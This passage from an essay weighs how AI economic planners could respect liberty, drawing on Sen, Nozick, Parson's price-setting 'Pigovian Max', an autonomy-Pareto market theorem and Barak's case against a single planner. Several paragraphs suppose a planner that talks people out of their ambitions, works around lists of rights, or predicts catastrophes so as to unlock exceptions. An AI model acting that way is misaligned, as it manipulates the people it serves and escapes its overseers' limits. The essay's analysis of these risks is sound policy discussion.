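A planner whose score always rises when everyone prefers a change will therefore sometimes override somebody's private choice. Here it can't let Lewd read the book, because both men would rather Prude read it. It must either make Prude read it, against his wishes, or keep it from both men, against Lewd's. One remedy is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, much as the planner could refuse to count disapproval of prayer meetings as damage. But somebody would have to decide which preferences are meddlesome, and it may be wrong to ignore parents who want their grown son to stop drinking.

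Prude and Lewd could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. To enforce the agreement, someone would have to watch Prude read.

Defining liberty as non-domination, as Pettit does, rather than as non-interference doesn't avoid the problem. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that Pettit's conception has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox.

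### Rights as limits on the planner

Nozick replied to Sen that rights shouldn't be used to rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which settles some matters, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, because those are their own decisions. This avoids a circular ranking, but both men would prefer that Prude read the book instead. A planner that respected rights in this way would have to accept a lower-scoring outcome even when everybody preferred the higher-scoring one.

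Nozick also distinguished between rights as goals and rights as constraints. Suppose the planner predicts that a mob will beat up three people tonight unless it locks up an innocent preacher. If its goal is to minimize rights violations, it should lock him up, since one violation is better than three. If rights are constraints, it must not violate the preacher's rights, even to stop other people from committing worse violations. It would have to protect the three people another way, such as by sending police.

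The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains why it is wrong to lock up a preacher to save three other people from a beating. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation because she is the one who will get better. Locking up the preacher, however, just uses him for the sake of the other three, because society is not a larger person who both suffers his imprisonment and benefits from their safety.

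This is a good argument against treating people's lives as entries in a single account, but it doesn't show that rights should never be overridden. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". He left open whether rights might be overridden to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror", and most people would probably lock up the preacher for one night to save a million lives. But if a planner could score higher without the constraints, an exception for catastrophes would give it a reason to predict them, so someone else would need to decide when the exception applied.

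Another of Nozick's concessions matters more for an AI planner. In one part of his book, he allowed people to infringe somebody's rights if they fully compensated that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he relied on the difficulty of compensating people properly to keep most rights strong. An AI planner might remove much of that difficulty. If it could calculate exactly what closing the bakery would cost the baker, it could pay her that amount and close it. It would owe her nothing if it expected the closure to make her better off.

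Rights of this kind only stop the planner from making people worse off. To protect people's choices, the law would have to forbid the planner to close the shop without the baker's consent, however much it offered to pay. Nozick returned to this stronger view of rights later in the book.

Firm limits of this kind would protect people from much interference, but the planner might still get around them. A right to choose any job means little if the planner sets wages so that only two jobs pay enough to live on, and a right to leave town means little if there is no bus. A planner that maximises its score within a list of rights will tend to sacrifice freedoms the list leaves out, for the same reason that it neglects whatever its score leaves out.

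Rights would protect people from domination only if somebody other than the planner enforced them. To govern themselves, citizens would also need to be able to change those rights. A hostile majority could then take rights away from minorities, which is why many constitutions make rights hard but not impossible to change.

### Leaving decisions with people

Parson's market-based design, Pigovian Max, depends less on measuring liberty because it adjusts prices instead of giving orders. Its taxes would vary more than ordinary sales taxes, though, and some would be much larger. They could drive very harmful products off the market and close firms that depend mainly on excess profits from market power. Parson thinks a liberal democracy could permit this, depending on the details. The costs Max imposed would have to be in proportion to the benefits, and it would have to phase in large changes.

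Anyone harmed by Max would also need an explanation, an independent review, and correction or compensation if the review found a mistake. The baker could use these rights better under Pigovian Max than under a planner that maximised a total score. If a tax on flour ruined her, the explanation would be an estimate of the damage done by growing wheat, and an outside scientist could check it. If the other planner closed her shop because the whole economy scored higher without it, she would have much less to dispute.

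Parson assumes that people without jobs could live decently, so workers might even have more freedom than they do now. Employers would have to make jobs attractive. Managers would still give orders and sometimes dismiss people, but losing a job would no longer be a disaster.

The personal assistants could protect some privacy, since each would pass on only what Max needed to set prices. The baker could tell hers that she was drinking too much or thinking of leaving her husband. But Max would still see her purchases, and might guess either secret from them. The protection would also depend on who built the assistant. If the same ministry supplied both it and Max, she would have to trust the ministry's claim that the two were separate.

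Votes on Max's four parameters would give citizens some self-determination, and Parson adds that a country should adopt Max only through a democratic decision, perhaps a constitutional one. That decision wouldn't by itself give citizens the right to remove Max later. The law could end Max's authority every ten years unless voters renewed it, but that would work only if the country kept enough people who could run it without Max.

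A person who disliked the planner might also want to leave. Parson's design makes this hard, because Max must have exclusive authority over the trade it covers. The government would have to suppress black markets, and Max would have to adjust the prices of imports and exports, much as proposed border taxes would stop firms from avoiding a carbon price. To opt out, the baker would have to emigrate and lose her customers, because she couldn't sell bread privately to her neighbours.

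### When a market respects autonomy

Personal assistants raise another question, which is whether markets still work well when AI systems do much of the choosing. *Post-AGI Economies*, which appeared in April 2026, answers it by extending the theorem that competitive markets are Pareto efficient. In the extended version, a person's welfare depends on her goods, her rights and the institutions she lives under. An outcome is "autonomy-Pareto efficient" if, under the same institutions, no possible change in goods or tradable rights would make someone better off and nobody worse off. A competitive market reaches such an outcome under seven assumptions:

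1. Society decides whose welfare counts before trading begins. This could include some AI systems.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, or society assigns it to someone or protects it.
3. AI assistants choose what is best for the people they act for, or face charges that lead them to do so.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without paying for it or answering to some authority.
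5. Prices or institutions take account of each product's quality and origin, who is liable for it, and whether any AI involved does what it should.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and buys what is best for them.
7. Welfare changes smoothly, and everyone would always like a little more of something that they can buy.

The proof starts by supposing that some other outcome would be better for one person and no worse for anybody else. Her share of it must cost more than what she has now, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better for the same money. In total, the new outcome would therefore cost more at current prices than the present one. But producers already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so they could not produce it.

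*Post-AGI Economies* also sets a limit on the harm an assistant can do if it chooses within its owner's budget. If the assistant's score for each purchase is always within 3 points of its true value to her, she can end up at most 6 points worse off than with the best purchase. In the worst case, the assistant overrates what it buys by 3 and underrates the best alternative by 3. This limit is more reassuring for an assistant that is slightly wrong about everything than for one that is badly wrong about a few things.

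The theorem is most useful as a list of assumptions to check. A planner that easily talks people out of their ambitions breaks the fourth assumption, even if every market clears. *Post-AGI Economies* suggests that a tax or a law could correct such manipulation, as a tax corrects pollution. But someone would have to work out what an ambition was worth to a person who no longer had it, and if the planner did the manipulating, someone other than the planner would have to impose the tax.

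The theorem can't show that people are free, because it compares outcomes only under the same institutions. A country where nobody may vote, or where the planner can close any shop at will, could be autonomy-Pareto efficient if no better outcome was possible under those rules. This would hold even if everyone might be better off under different rules. The theorem therefore covers some conditions for free individual choice but not collective self-determination.

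### Refusing to have a single planner

In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues that no single entity should be in charge, not even the right AI or the right people, and that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. In his view, a model's good character is no substitute for democracy. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

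Barak takes as his model the Californian hobbyists who turned computers from huge corporate machines into personal ones in the 1970s. He admits AI is moving in the opposite direction. Better systems need more computation, so they are getting larger and more expensive, and he worries that power will end up with a few companies or with AI itself. But he thinks legislators and the public can still choose otherwise, and that they can't expect to reach a decentralized future by centralized means.

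The baker would be much better off with several planners than with one. If one refused her, she could try another, as she can with banks today. Voters could dismiss a planner more safely if a second one could take over the payroll and the hospital deliveries the next morning. People could also check each planner's figures against the others'. None of this would help much if all the planners ran on the same model or belonged to the same few owners, because they might then make the same mistakes and refuse the same people.

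The main argument for central authority is safety. If many groups control powerful AI, the most careless of them may decide what happens to everybody. Barak accepts that these risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In both cases, he says, people later decided that the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it.

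These examples are less convincing for threats that could kill millions, since a society might not get the chance to decide later that it had overreacted. But the safety argument supports an authority much narrower than an economy-wide planner. A government can control dangerous pathogens or inspect the largest data centres without deciding how many bakeries a town should have.

Coordination gives a stronger reason to centralize economic decisions. Parson's case for Max is that a single system can take account of costs that separate decision-makers ignore. Suppose ten regions share a river, each with its own planner, and the $150 of damage from a tonne of fertilizer falls equally on all ten. A planner that cares only about its own region will charge $15 a tonne. The second farmer and his supplier, who stand to gain $100 between them, will then go ahead with a sale that leaves the ten regions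 $50 worse off in total.

The regions could agree to let a joint river authority set the charge. It would have power over only one kind of damage, and a region that objected could argue its case or threaten to leave. Countries already manage some shared rivers roughly this way. But the regions would also share air, railways and diseases, and if each had its own authority, the authorities would sometimes conflict. For example, the river authority might want less fertilizer while the food authority wanted more. The regions would then have to negotiate a compromise, which would probably take longer to reach and be less efficient than Max's answer, but they could reopen it later.
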